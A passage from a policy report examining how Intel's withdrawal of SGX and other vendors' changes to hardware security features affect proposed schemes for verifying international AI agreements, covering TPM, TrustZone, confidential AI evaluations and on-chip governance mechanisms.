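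Intel's Transactional Synchronization Extensions (TSX) are a performance feature, not a security feature, but Intel switched them off on chips it had already sold. TSX speeds up programs that do many things at once, such as databases, by letting one part of the program change several pieces of shared data in a single step without first locking out the other parts. Intel introduced TSX in 2013 and disabled it through a microcode update the next year because of a serious bug. In 2019 researchers showed that attackers could use TSX to leak data from other programs, and in 2021 Intel issued microcode that disabled it by default on many older processors.

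TSX has survived on some larger servers. Product in Detail, a site that collects retail specifications, lists it for a 2023 Xeon Gold processor, while the retailer Leverify lists it as absent from an entry-level Xeon launched the same year. As with SGX, Intel kept TSX longest in the products whose buyers had the most use for it.

Intel can use an update to disable circuits in chips it has already sold, as it did with TSX. Nothing suggests that it plans to do this to SGX on servers. If it did, the inspected state could refuse the update, but the verifying state would then see the machine's status as "OutOfDate".

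Losing MPX or TSX did less damage than losing SGX because programs could run without them. Processors without MPX ignore its instructions, so a program built for it still runs, but without the checks. Programs that use TSX need an ordinary locking method as a fallback anyway, because a transaction can always fail, so they only run more slowly when Intel turns it off. A program that has to prove something to a remote party has no such fallback. Without SGX, PowerDVD stopped playing films, and the two states' checking program would stop producing quotes.

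### Changes at AMD and Microsoft

AMD has kept Secure Encrypted Virtualization (SEV), its protection for virtual machines, but has changed it a great deal. The 2017 version encrypted a virtual machine's memory but did not stop a malicious host from rearranging that memory or restoring old contents. In 2021 AMD added SEV-SNP, in which the processor keeps a table of which virtual machine owns each page of memory and blocks host software from tampering with that memory.

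Owners of earlier AMD servers could not get SEV-SNP through an update, because it needs new circuits. SEV-SNP also changed attestation by letting the virtual machine request a signed report at any time, whereas under the original SEV the customer checks the virtual machine while the host is starting it. Verifiers who had written software for the original method had to write more for the new one.

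AMD's newer processors can still run the older kind of protected virtual machine, so existing systems still work. But machines with very different defences would satisfy an agreement that required only "AMD SEV", much as both the consumer and server designs of SGX would satisfy one that required "a valid SGX quote".

Vendors can also drop enclaves that don't depend on special processor features. Microsoft offers enclaves isolated by Windows's own virtualization software, but in 2025 it deprecated them on Windows 11 version 23H2 and earlier and on Windows Server 2022 and earlier. It still supports them on newer versions, so affected users can upgrade Windows, which is much easier than replacing a processor. But a company that had built on Windows Server 2022 had less than four years before the deprecation notice.

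### How Intel divided SGX between product tiers

In 2021, Intel sold one processor design, Rocket Lake, for both desktop computers and small servers. It listed SGX as deprecated on the desktop version. On the server version, the Xeon E-2300, it doubled enclave memory to 512 MB, according to CRN's *Intel's New Xeon E-2300 CPUs Bring Rocket Lake To Entry-Level Servers*. Intel promoted the line as offering "entry-level support" for smaller SGX jobs, such as managing encryption keys.

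The cost of the circuits therefore doesn't explain the consumer withdrawal well, at least for that generation. Intel had a desktop design that could run SGX but chose to offer the feature only to server customers. It may have saved money on testing and support for millions of PCs, or wanted to give businesses a reason to buy a Xeon, but both explanations are guesses.

Small servers then lost SGX too, with far less publicity than in October 2026. Fischer's *Intel Xeon E-2400 and Xeon 6300* lists those two lines as the successors to the E-2300. The E-2400 came out in late 2023. Intel's November 2024 list of processors with SGX includes the E-2300 but not the E-2400, and Leverify's long specification for one E-2400 model has no entry for SGX. The Xeon 6300 very likely also lacks it, because Intel documents it together with the E-2400 and two generations of desktop processors.

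The E-2400's lack of SGX does not contradict Intel's assurance about Xeon Scalable processors, because the E-2400 belongs to a different Xeon line. But a customer who took the assurance to cover all Xeon processors would have been wrong within two years. The Xeon 6300 adds to the confusion because it lacks SGX but shares the Xeon 6 name with large server processors that have it.

Within the main server lines, the amount of memory available to enclaves depended on the model. These are the default maximums per processor in Intel's list as it stood in March 2026:

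| Processor line | Smallest enclave memory | Largest enclave memory |
|---|---|---|
| Xeon E-2300 | 0.5 GB | 0.5 GB |
| 3rd-generation Xeon Scalable | 8 GB | 512 GB |
| 4th-generation Xeon Scalable | 64 GB | 512 GB |
| 5th-generation Xeon Scalable | 64 GB | 512 GB |
| Xeon 6 models from 2024 | 512 GB | 512 GB |

Intel seems to have set many of these limits on enclave memory for commercial reasons. Two 3rd-generation models, the Gold 5318Y and the Gold 5318S, have the same core count, speeds and cache, but the first allows 64 GB of enclave memory and the second 512 GB. The higher-grade Platinum 8358P, with 32 cores, allows only 8 GB, the same as Intel's cheaper Silver models.

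The limits on enclave memory became more generous over time, so the main server line does not show Intel steadily making SGX more expensive. The two states' checking program is so small that the limits would not have affected it anyway, but a company that wanted to run a large database in an enclave had to choose its processor much more carefully.

### Intel On Demand

Intel also tried charging for features after the sale. According to Tom's Hardware's *Intel quietly kills controversial 'pay as you go' chip licensing initiative*, Intel planned to sell 4th-generation Xeon processors and then charge a premium when customers activated extra functions for particular workloads. Intel first called the scheme Software Defined Silicon and later Intel On Demand. It told customers they could save money by paying for a capability only once they needed it.

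TechSpot lists SGX among the features the scheme supported, along with several circuits for moving, compressing and analysing data. Intel probably sold larger enclaves rather than SGX itself, because every 4th- and 5th-generation model on its list has some enclave memory without payment. Intel calls these amounts "default" maximums.

Intel archived the public software for On Demand, its pay-to-unlock scheme for CPU features, on November 10, 2025, and does not plan to support it further. HotHardware's *Intel Appears To Kill Pay-To-Unlock CPU Feature Model* found that 4th- and 5th-generation Xeon processors had On Demand but Xeon 6 did not. TechRadar attributed its end to customers, especially cloud companies, who refused to pay extra for functions already built into processors they had bought. Intel gave little public explanation, but the absence of On Demand from Xeon 6 fits that account.

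So customers can sometimes defeat a price increase, at least when large buyers object. The episode also left a smaller problem for anyone who had planned to activate a feature later. Intel's code is still public and others may copy it, but a copy presumably cannot issue a new licence. Two states relying on paid activation would therefore need to buy it at the start for every machine, including spares.

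### The last SGX generation and the missing cheaper platform

Intel cancelled the eight-channel version of Diamond Rapids well before it announced the end of SGX, and it did not give SGX as a reason. It told ServeTheHome (*Intel Cancels its Mainstream Next-Gen Xeon Server Processors*) that it was simplifying the platform around sixteen channels and would extend that version's benefits "down the stack", meaning to cheaper models.

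According to ServeTheHome, the smaller platform usually costs less because the processor socket is smaller, the motherboard can be cheaper, and a buyer who needs a moderate number of cores does not have to pay for a system designed around the largest chips. The current eight-channel line, the Xeon 6700P and 6500P, has sold well for that reason. It is also common in AI servers. ServeTheHome found the 6700P more often than Intel's larger 6900P among entries in a recent round of MLPerf, a benchmark for AI training.

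Memory may add to the cost. Two hosting companies, OpenMetal and Cherry Servers, say that Intel requires memory in every channel for SGX to work, and OpenMetal says the same of TDX. If Intel keeps this rule, a Diamond Rapids machine will need at least sixteen memory modules per processor, where an eight-channel machine would have needed eight. With 16 GB modules, the minimum would rise from 128 GB to 256 GB per processor, though the checking program would use almost none of it.

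The cheaper eight-channel platform may return just after SGX disappears. Mujtaba, in *Intel Intros Diamond Rapids “Xeon 7” CPUs Built On 18A-P*, expects Coral Rapids, the generation after Diamond Rapids, to include eight-channel versions. A buyer in 2028 might then have to choose between an older, larger server with SGX and a newer, smaller one without it.

### What the cheapest SGX machine cost in 2019 and 2026

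In 2019 SGX was available in very cheap computers. One of Intel's NUC mini-PCs, with a Celeron processor and SGX, sold for roughly $130 without memory or storage, so a student could afford one for writing or attacking enclaves.

In November 2026, one of the cheapest new machines with SGX was a small rack server, listed from €1,290 in the retailer Happyware's catalogue, *Technological excellence thanks to Intel servers*. It has a Xeon D-1718T, a four-core processor from 2022 that Intel lists as supporting SGX. The price almost certainly includes the processor, which is soldered to the board, but it may not include memory.

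Happyware also offers a server for the Xeon E-2300 from €1,295, but it also accepts Pentium processors, so the Xeon may cost extra. A similar server for the newer E-2400, which lacks SGX, starts at €1,283. In this part of the market, a buyer pays almost nothing more for SGX but has to accept an older design.

The cheapest servers in the mainstream lines cost more. In June 2026, Happyware listed rack servers for 3rd-generation Xeon Scalable processors from €1,843 and for the 4th and 5th generations from €1,903. These prices probably exclude the processors, since they are socketed, and the buyer also has to fill all eight memory channels.

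The entry price for a new SGX machine has therefore risen about tenfold in seven years. The comparison is rough, because a rack server is a better computer than a mini-PC, and a buyer could pay less than €1,290 by assembling a Xeon E machine from parts or perhaps by going to another shop. But even a machine at half that price would cost several times what the NUC did.

A few thousand euros would not matter to either of the two states, but it matters more to the people who might test the technology for them. Independent researchers found many of SGX's flaws, and they could do much of that work on ordinary PCs. TDX has only ever been available on servers, so fewer people can afford to take a machine apart.

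SGX machines can also be rented, though a cheap one may not be of much use for attestation. Cherry Servers lists four SGX-capable processor models, two of which belong to the Xeon E3 v5 line of 2015. Those two can still run an enclave, but they are among the chips that lost attestation when Intel closed its original attestation service.

### Features that have lasted

The Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip, has been in computers for more than twenty years. It stores keys and signs evidence about the software a machine has started, and some cloud providers use it in place of SGX's counters. It accumulates measurements in registers, much as TDX does.

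The Trusted Computing Group, an industry body, publishes the TPM standard, and any company can build a chip that follows it, as Infineon, STMicroelectronics and Nuvoton do. Intel and AMD also provide the same functions in firmware, so many computers have a TPM without a separate chip. If one maker left the market, a computer company could buy from another, and the computer's software would send the same commands. A remote verifier would only have to add the new maker's root certificate to its list of trusted certificates.

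Microsoft made the TPM hard to drop by officially requiring version 2.0 for Windows 11, released in 2021. A PC maker that left it out to save money would have trouble selling its computers, and a processor company that stopped supporting it would lose PC makers as customers.

Even so, the TPM went through a disruptive redesign. Version 2.0 is not compatible with version 1.2, so developers had to rewrite software that used the older commands, and many owners of older PCs could not officially install Windows 11. An agreement written around TPM 1.2 would also have needed revising, but its parties could have bought the replacement from several suppliers.

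TrustZone, from the British chip designer Arm, dates from the early 2000s. It divides a processor into a normal world, which runs the phone's operating system and apps, and a secure world, which handles data such as fingerprints and payment keys. Each memory request carries a marker that shows the rest of the chip which world it came from, so the basic mechanism needs little extra circuitry. Arm licenses its designs to many chip makers, and phone makers have built their security around TrustZone for years.

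Neither a TPM nor TrustZone could replace SGX in the two-state scheme. A TPM cannot run the checking program. TrustZone could, but the device's maker usually decides what may run in the secure world, and TrustZone alone does not give a verifier a standard quote that works across manufacturers. These features may have lasted partly because they do simpler jobs. A feature that runs any program, hides it from the machine's owner and proves its identity to an outside party has many more ways to fail and costs more to maintain.

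### What separates the two groups

| Feature | Who makes it | Who needs it | Outcome so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| MPX | Intel | Very few programs | Gone from new hardware since 2019 |
| TSX | Intel | Some databases and similar software | Off on many PCs, kept on some servers |
| SGX | Intel | PC film players, some cloud services | Gone from PCs and small servers, ending on large ones |
| TPM | Several companies | Windows 11 | In use for over twenty years, with one incompatible redesign |
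| TrustZone | Many companies, under licence from Arm | Phone makers | In use for over twenty years |

A requirement helps keep a feature in production only if the chip maker would lose substantial sales by ignoring it. The Ultra HD Blu-ray rules came close to mandating SGX on PCs, but few people bought a PC to play those discs, whereas nearly every PC maker needs to sell computers that run Windows. Two states that required SGX for a few thousand servers would have influence over Intel closer to that of the film studios than to that of Microsoft.

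Having several suppliers also protects buyers, because the feature remains available if one company drops it. TrustZone gives less of this protection than the TPM, because all its makers depend on Arm's designs. If Arm replaced it, they would probably follow, though not all at once.

Large customers did not stop Intel from withdrawing SGX from servers. Microsoft had built Azure services on SGX, but it could also offer virtual machines protected by TDX or by AMD's technology. Intel kept Microsoft as a customer, and on November 18, 2026, it announced a closer collaboration on Azure that covers Xeon processors and security capabilities (Intel, 2026). Large customers protect a feature mainly when they have no acceptable substitute and are willing to tell the vendor so.

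The work of maintaining a feature probably affects whether it lasts more than the chip area it takes up. TSX needed repeated fixes, compiler and operating system developers grew tired of maintaining MPX, and SGX needs certificates, patch lists and enclaves from Intel for as long as anyone uses it. Taking up little chip area may have helped TrustZone last, but Intel withheld SGX from Rocket Lake even though the design already had it.

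Intel's Trusted Execution Technology, which measures the software that a machine starts, does not fit this pattern well. Only Intel makes it, and no mainstream operating system requires it for installation. Yet Intel (2022) still listed it in the datasheet for the desktop generation that lost SGX, and Leverify lists it for the E-2400 model. A feature can evidently survive for a long time without a mandate or a second supplier, perhaps because it costs the maker little to keep.

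These cases cannot show how often hardware security features fail. MPX, TSX and SGX are well known because Intel dropped or disabled them, and the TPM and TrustZone because they survived. Counting only those five gives a failure rate of 60%. Intel's desktop datasheet describes eleven more security technologies that it kept, including instructions for encryption and a setting that stops data from running as code. Including them lowers the rate to 19%, but some are single instructions that would cost almost nothing to keep, and a list of what Intel kept leaves out what it had already removed. A real estimate would first need a rule for whether a case such as TSX, disabled on some chips and sold on others, counts as a failure. It would then need a list of every security feature that chip makers launched in a given period, with each one followed to the present.

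## How exposed are the proposed schemes for verifying AI agreements?

None of the main proposals for verifying AI agreements requires SGX, so Intel's decision does not make any of them unworkable. But several need similar features, mostly in the accelerators that train and run AI models, and those features depend on the plans of Nvidia, AMD, Intel and the large cloud companies.

### What each proposal needs from a chip

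Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, describe six layers of verification for states that use thousands of AI chips. They think a full version of any one layer could verify compliance without the others:

1. Security features inside the AI chips record what the chips do.
2. Network taps copy some of the data that passes between chips.
3. Analog sensors measure physical signs of activity, such as power use.
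4. Whistleblower programmes encourage staff to report violations.
5. Interviewers question staff and look for inconsistencies.
6. Intelligence agencies collect their own evidence.

Only the on-chip layer needs a security feature from the AI chip maker. It relies on secure boot, which stops a chip from starting with unapproved system software. That software controls the chip, so it can sign a record of the code and data behind each model. The verifying state compares these records with what the other state declared. If the chip's owner can never turn secure boot off, they can't load different software that omits a forbidden training run from the records. Confidential computing would help keep the records private, but Baker and colleagues do not require it for this layer.

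Chip makers already use secure boot widely for their own cybersecurity, which makes it a safer choice than SGX. But verification needs an unusual version that leaves evidence if the owner tampers with it and protects a private key from the owner. The chip maker usually decides which software counts as approved, and a state that distrusts the chip maker would want the verifier to decide instead. A company could sell chips with secure boot for decades without offering this version. According to Baker and colleagues, getting suitable designs into leading AI chips is an unsolved problem.

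*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) surveys ways to locate AI chips, check that known chips are not doing a large training run, and check that evaluations of a model are genuine.

To locate chips, a state could send inspectors to count them and install cameras. It could also check each chip's location remotely by having the chip answer signed messages from servers around the world, since a slow answer means the chip is far from the server. The remote method needs a private key that the owner cannot extract, while inspections need no special chip feature.

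The method Scher and Thiergart consider most promising for ruling out large training runs also needs little from the chip maker. The states could let a group of, say, 128 chips exchange data quickly with one another but only slowly with the outside world. The outside link would be fast enough to answer users' questions in text but too slow for the chips to join a large training run. This probably needs only minor changes to existing technology, plus physical access to make sure nobody adds a faster connection.

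The approach to evaluations is more exposed because it uses a specific product, Nvidia's Confidential Computing. This product lets an accelerator run code that both parties have approved without revealing either party's data to the other.

The proposed flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (flexHEGs) would use purpose-built hardware. A separate guarantee processor inside a tamper-resistant enclosure would monitor an AI chip and produce verifiable claims about what the chip does. In *Part III* of a series on the idea, Aarne and Petrie (2025) prefer not to rely on commercial security modules. They explain that companies build those modules for lower stakes, rush new chips to market, and often tie the security functions so closely to their own processors that a government could not easily make another manufacturer copy them.

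A purpose-built design would avoid much of this, but the first flexHEGs might not be purpose-built. Aarne and Petrie expect early versions may be improvised on specific chips, and an international body would start with an interim standard based on existing technology. The proposal could therefore be most exposed to vendors' plans in its first years.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) compares twenty mechanisms for monitoring, verifying and enforcing rules on AI hardware. Nine of them need no security feature in the chip: cloud billing records, classification of workloads, identity checks on cloud customers, power monitoring, chip registries, inspections, cloud access controls, export controls, and restrictions on chipmaking equipment. But Ansari finds that the mechanisms a treaty most needs, such as counting operations on the chip, are among the least mature. Chip makers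 would first have to introduce the features those mechanisms need.

### Cryptography that a patch cannot change

Ansari also repeats a warning from the Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry group, about "crypto-agility", the ability to replace one cryptographic method with another. If a method built into a chip's circuits becomes unsafe, the owner has to replace the chip.

If a chip uses a fixed circuit to check the signature on its system software, anyone who learns to forge that kind of signature can make the chip accept any software. The vendor can patch software that runs later, but the chip still checks the patch with the same circuit. A large enough quantum computer could forge the elliptic-curve signatures that many of these systems use.

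Purpose-built hardware can have the same weakness. Ansari describes a design by Petrie for an AI chip that stops working without regular authorisation. The design scatters up to 10,000 small security blocks across the chip. Each block has about 40,000 transistors, its own circuit for checking elliptic-curve signatures, and a public key in permanent memory. Together, 10,000 blocks would use 400 million transistors, only 0.5% of the number in an Nvidia H100, but nobody could update their signature method.

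Even a vendor that never changed its plans could not promise a fifteen-year life for a chip of this kind. The states would have to plan to replace the chip if the cryptography failed.

### Evaluations that have already run

In 2024, the UK's AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute, tested confidential evaluation with the AI company Anthropic and OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, describe how it worked:

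1. Anthropic and the institute each put their private material on their own server, along with a made-up version that had the same format.
2. A researcher used the made-up versions to write the evaluation code.
3. Both organisations reviewed the code and checked the enclave's attestation.
4. Both approved the run, and their servers sent the private material to the enclave over encrypted connections.
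5. The enclave returned the results to the researcher, then shut down and deleted what was left.

The enclave combined AMD's SEV-SNP with an Nvidia H100 on Microsoft's Azure cloud. Microsoft and Nvidia ran the services that checked the attestation. Trask and colleagues point out that someone else could run such a service, but it would still check signatures made with keys in the vendors' hardware.

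The pilot used no Intel feature, so the end of SGX would not stop anyone from repeating it. A similar evaluation on an Intel server could depend on SGX even if its write-up did not mention SGX. Ansari describes a trusted execution environment on the central processor that checks the H100's attestation reports. On Intel's current servers, that environment would normally be TDX, and an SGX enclave still signs TDX's quotes.

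The pilot tested the procedure more than the security. Anthropic supplied GPT-2, an old public model, instead of its own, and the institute used five rows from a biology dataset. The participants took 28 minutes and 3 seconds to agree on the evaluation and run it, including 1 minute and 11 seconds waiting for the computers. They therefore spent most of the time deciding what to run, and much of that work would carry over to another vendor's hardware.

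In August 2026, Google DeepMind let Singapore's AI Safety Institute and AVERI, a research institute for AI verification, evaluate Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, with both sides using real confidential material. The 2024 pilot had used only public material, according to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*.

*Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) reports that the evaluation used Confidential Space, a Google Cloud product. Google therefore supplied both the model and the protected place for testing it. If Google withdrew Confidential Space, the evaluators would need another cloud that Google DeepMind was willing to send its model to.

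The technical report *Double Blind Evals* (2026) explains that one party launches and pays for the enclave, which gives it only one special privilege, the ability to turn the enclave off. This is a minor nuisance in a voluntary test, but in an agreement between rival states, a host that expected a bad result could end the test.

*Attestable Audits* (2025) describes a system that should be easier to move between vendors, though the two states would first have to approve the new version. The researchers built their prototype on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves and designed the protocol to work with TDX and SEV-SNP too, but left those versions for future work. They chose a basic design that many platforms could support, even though it limited the size of model they could test.

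A single evaluation depends little on a vendor's product plans, because it takes an afternoon and its result stands even if the vendor drops the feature a year later. The exposure comes from promising to repeat the evaluation for every new model over many years.

### Exposure by scheme

The table shows how each of the four possible changes by a vendor would affect each scheme.

| Scheme or layer | Feature it needs | Supplier | If dropped | If redesigned | If priced up | If unserviced | What remains |
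|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baker and colleagues: on-chip layer | Permanent secure boot and a protected key | AI chip makers | New chips give no reliable record of their work | States must inspect the new design | Extra cost on every AI chip | Known flaws stay open | Taps, sensors, staff reports, interviews and intelligence |
| Baker and colleagues: taps and sensors | No security feature in the AI chip | Makers of separate devices | No direct loss | New network links may need new taps | No direct loss | States must maintain their own devices | The on-chip layer, staff reports, interviews and intelligence |
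| Scher and Thiergart: remote location checks | Protected key in each chip | AI chip makers | New chips cannot prove where they are | Verifier needs new software | Extra cost on every AI chip | A leaked key lets the owner fake a location | Inspectors and cameras |
| Scher and Thiergart: confidential evaluations | Nvidia's Confidential Computing | Nvidia | One side must reveal its model or its test | States must approve the setup again | Probably fewer evaluations | Owner may be able to forge results | Tests in a data centre that both sides trust |
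| FlexHEGs: improvised early versions | Existing security modules | Chip makers | New chips need another module | Rules and software need rewriting | Slower adoption | Known flaws stay open | A purpose-built version, if one is ready |
| UK pilot | SEV-SNP and the H100's enclave | AMD and Nvidia, through Microsoft | No new runs on the same design | Both sides must check the new attestation | Little effect at this scale | Attestation may fail | The review procedure, on other hardware |
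| Gemini evaluation | Confidential Space | Google | Evaluators need another cloud | Both sides must check the new attestation | Little effect at this scale | Attestation may fail | The review procedure, on another cloud |

Higher prices matter most when every AI chip needs the feature. Baker and colleagues estimate that replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. They use the figure to show what a flaw in the chips' security features could cost, but states would face the same cost if their existing chips lacked a feature they needed.

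### What the authors say about withdrawn products

These authors discuss several related problems but say little about product withdrawal. Baker and colleagues list six reasons to doubt the security features of AI chips, including poor track records, untrusted supply chains and the difficulty of fixing hardware after manufacture. They don't list the possibility that a vendor might stop offering a feature, but they do warn that tightening a chip's security could mean delaying or replacing the whole chip, "which goes against commercial incentives".

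Ansari calls the history of SGX "cautionary" because of its repeated security flaws, and recommends TDX as more relevant to AI because it can protect a whole virtual machine. The paper came out six months before Intel announced the end of SGX. Its chapter on constraints covers algorithmic progress, distributed training, physical attacks, politics, the concentration of chip manufacturing, and the blurring line between training a model and using it, but does not separately discuss vendors dropping features.

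One of Ansari's examples is a proposal from the research organisation RAND to cut an accelerator to 1% of its performance when its licence expires. Ansari reports that RAND compared this to Intel On Demand, which RAND described as a commercially viable product. However, Intel had archived the public software for On Demand five months before Ansari's paper appeared. The technical comparison still holds, but On Demand is now poor evidence that customers will accept paid licences in hardware.

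*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposed agreements but states that it does not assess legal, commercial or sovereignty problems. It also leaves out central processors. These limits are reasonable for a study of technical feasibility, but they exclude decisions like Intel's withdrawal of SGX.

### The fragility argument

The worry about vendors' plans can be written as an argument with four premises:

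1. The verification scheme needs a particular hardware feature.
2. Commercial demand decides how long the chip maker keeps that feature.
3. Verification adds too little demand to change the decision.
4. The agreement lasts longer than the products that have the feature.

If all four are true, the agreement will probably lose its evidence before it ends, even if nobody cheats or finds a security flaw.

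### Do the schemes need the feature?

Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison of eight proposed agreements suggests that most do not depend entirely on chip features. Four include on-chip verification, and all four also include separate monitoring devices and on-site inspectors. Seven of the eight include inspectors. The exception, a 2025 proposal by Aguirre, relies more on bandwidth limits, kill switches and cryptographic proof of how a model was trained. It is probably the most exposed, because inspectors could not take over if the hardware controls disappeared.

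Some newer designs try to avoid the dependence. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a device that taps the network traffic entering and leaving a cluster of AI chips and keeps a record for later checks. The AI chips need no enclave, so their maker could drop confidential computing without disabling the device. But nobody has deployed it, and the researchers describe their design as schematic.

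Verification depends most on chip makers' product plans when a task needs secrecy. Baker and colleagues want states to declare their models, data and training code without revealing them to the verifier. They suggest using either confidential computing or a separate computer cluster whose security both states can check. If confidential computing disappeared, the states would need the cluster, and the network taps and sensors might need it too because their data is also sensitive. Losing a chip feature could therefore make the off-chip layers harder to run, even though the taps and sensors would still work.

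### Does commercial demand decide how long a feature lasts?

Cloud customers' preferences largely decided the fate of SGX, as LeMagIT's account suggests, and probably that of On Demand.

The obvious reply is that verification now benefits from demand from AI companies, which want to protect their models and their customers' data whether or not any states sign an agreement. Anthropic has published a paper on confidential inference, which means running a model without exposing it or the user's data to the operator of the machine. The paper covers both accelerators with their own protection and ways of connecting an ordinary accelerator to a protected central processor. According to the survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), support in graphics processors has made trusted execution environments practical for AI.

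There is real demand for confidential computing, but the main AI products do not yet offer it. *Beyond Training* (2026) found that none of the four AI vendors it examined let customers use Nvidia's confidential computing through their standard programming interfaces. Google offered confidential virtual machines elsewhere in its cloud, but not for ordinary requests to Gemini. Anthropic and OpenAI did not document confidential inference as a service. AI companies may still use the technology internally or add it later, but it is too early to assume that customer demand will keep chip makers supporting it.

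Customer demand may also sustain a version of the technology that is of little use to a verifier. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* describes a trend towards very low overhead, even when this weakens resistance to physical attacks. That suits most cloud customers, but neither it nor Intel's removal of the integrity tree from server SGX would suit a state whose rival owns the machines.

Steady support for a feature in recent products is only weak evidence that the support will continue. According to Intel, every new Xeon generation since the fourth has included TDX, but SGX was also included in consecutive generations of the main server line before Intel decided to end it.

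### Is verification too small a customer?

A scheme's exposure depends on what the agreement requires. Intel would lose little by ignoring the two states' few thousand servers, but a chip maker would find it much harder to ignore an agreement that required a feature in every large AI cluster.

Koopmanschap and Barten cite figures from the research group Epoch AI that put the world's stock of advanced AI chips at 20.2 million. Epoch traced 15.7 million of them, or 78%, to particular companies. If those companies' governments required new chips to have a security feature before they could be used, Nvidia and its competitors would have as much reason to include it as PC makers have to include a TPM.

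Governments could therefore make the premise false by requiring the feature or paying for it, as the next section discusses. Some governments already take an interest in the technology. In *Hardware-Enabled Security*, Bartock, Souppaya and Knoll have drafted guidance on confidential computing in the cloud for the US standards agency NIST, and Knoll works for Intel. But this guidance is for cloud customers and doesn't require chip makers to keep a feature.

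Government requirements can also be short-lived. A US executive order in October 2023 required companies to report large AI training runs, but another order revoked it fifteen months later, in January 2025. SGX will have lasted far longer on mainstream servers. A treaty would be harder to cancel than an executive order, but a stable requirement would still have to survive changes of government.

Timing is also a difficulty, because there will be no demand for verification until states want an agreement, and by then chip makers will have settled the main features of their next products. The states would have to start with features that already existed for other reasons. In this early period, demand for verification would be too small to influence the chip makers.

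### Do agreements outlast the products?

A fifteen-year agreement is clearly exposed to changes in chip makers' product plans, but a three-year agreement might not be. States could sign short agreements and renew them with updated technical terms, although each renewal would give a reluctant state a chance to leave.

Owners replace data-centre chips every few years. This is often a reason for optimism, because the states need only a suitable successor each time, and new chips can be better for verification. *Attestable Audits* reported in 2025 that confidential computing did not work across several graphics processors, so it could not be used for the largest models. Ansari repeated this in April 2026 from an older source, which also reported Nvidia's suggestion that its next generation would add this ability. The limit may therefore no longer apply.

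But regular replacement helps only if the successor is ready in time. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need eighteen months to four years to develop on-chip metering, which counts a chip's operations, and another four years to deploy it widely, for a total of five and a half to eight years.

Suppose an accelerator maker gave the same notice as Intel, about twenty months from the announcement to the first product without the feature. If owners then used the last suitable chips for five years, the states would have six years and eight months to get a replacement into wide use. They would finish fourteen months early on the fast estimate and sixteen months late on the slow one. This assumes that work on the replacement began on the day of the announcement. If another vendor already sold a suitable feature, the states would need much less time.

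### Can the other layers take over?

Baker and colleagues designed their six layers partly so that the verifying state could still detect violations if one layer failed. If each layer had a 50% chance of catching a particular violation, and the layers failed independently, the violation would escape all six with a probability of 0.5⁶, or 1.6%. Without the on-chip layer, this would double to 3.1%, which would weaken verification but not ruin the agreement.

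The calculation is much less reassuring today, because Baker and colleagues expect states to be able to get around the on-chip and off-chip layers until researchers make substantial progress. With only whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence agencies, the chance of missing the violation would be 12.5%. The layers could also fail together, for instance if the network taps relied on the same confidential computing to protect their data.

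If a chip maker dropped a feature that was too insecure to trust, the verifying state would lose very little now. It would lose more later if the states had come to rely on an on-chip layer and had let the other layers of verification decline because the chip gave cheaper and more precise evidence.

Koopmanschap and Barten include a last resort that does not depend on any vendor. If the verifying state cannot tell what a group of chips is doing, the owner must switch them off, and inspectors can check that they stay off. Under this rule, the inspected state in the two-state example could no longer let its SGX servers wear out, blame Intel and carry on training. It would lose the use of its AI chips, so it would have a strong reason to keep providing evidence.

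The rule would also give the vendor, or its government, a great deal of power. If Nvidia stopped servicing a chip that only one of the states used, that state might have to shut down its data centres while its rival's kept running. Ansari warns that states will object to any system that lets chip-producing countries disable their hardware remotely. They would probably object to this too, even if the vendor ended support for ordinary commercial reasons.

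Inspections could allow the data centres to keep running while the states arranged a replacement, and Scher and Thiergart argue that greater physical access can often substitute for missing technology. Some tasks, such as counting chips or checking network cables, would require only modest access. But to replace the checking program itself, inspectors might have to examine the training code and records, which the two states wanted an enclave to make unnecessary.

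## What would make verification less dependent on one vendor's plans?

The two states can start to reduce their dependence on Intel before they buy or build anything, by changing the wording of their agreement. Instead of asking for "a valid SGX quote", they could list the properties that the evidence must have and accept any product that has them:

1. The evidence identifies the exact program that ran, and the verifying state can check it with material it already holds.
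2. The machine's owner cannot change the program's memory or put back old contents, even with physical access.
3. The owner cannot swap the program's saved records for an older copy without the verifying state noticing.
4. A named organisation has promised to repair flaws until a stated date.

If Intel dropped SGX, either state could propose another product without renegotiating the text. The list also guards against redesigns. Server SGX, for example, would have been excluded for lacking the second property.

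The second property also rules out TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP, because neither vendor promises to stop physical attacks. The states would have to weaken the property or provide the missing protection themselves, for instance with a jointly guarded room, and it is better to find this out while drafting.

The wording is easy to draft, but someone has to judge whether a product qualifies, and a state that wanted to escape the cap could reject every candidate. The Ultra HD Blu-ray rules apparently allowed any adequate hardware method, but PC owners still lost playback because only one method had been approved. The states should therefore approve at least two products before signing and start testing another whenever the number falls to one.

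### A common format for the evidence

Each vendor's quotes have their own layout and certificates, so a verifier needs separate software for each. A common format would put the program's measurement, the patch versions and the verifier's random number in the same places whichever chip produced the quote. In August 2026, the confidential computing company OPAQUE announced TRACE, an open standard of this kind, with AMD and Intel among its collaborators (OPAQUE, 2026). The announcement does not commit either company to keeping a feature in its chips.

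A shared format makes it easier to switch when a vendor drops or redesigns a product, but it doesn't affect prices or servicing. Two vendors' measurements could also still mean different things, so the states would still have to decide what each one proves.

### Splitting trust, as Signal does

Signal has gone further and built a service that uses three vendors' enclaves at once. People who lose their phones lose the keys to their message history unless they have a backup, and Signal does not want to be able to read those backups. Connell, Fang and colleagues describe Signal's solution, Secure Value Recovery 3 (SVR3), in *Secret Key Recovery in a Global-Scale End-to-End Encryption System*.

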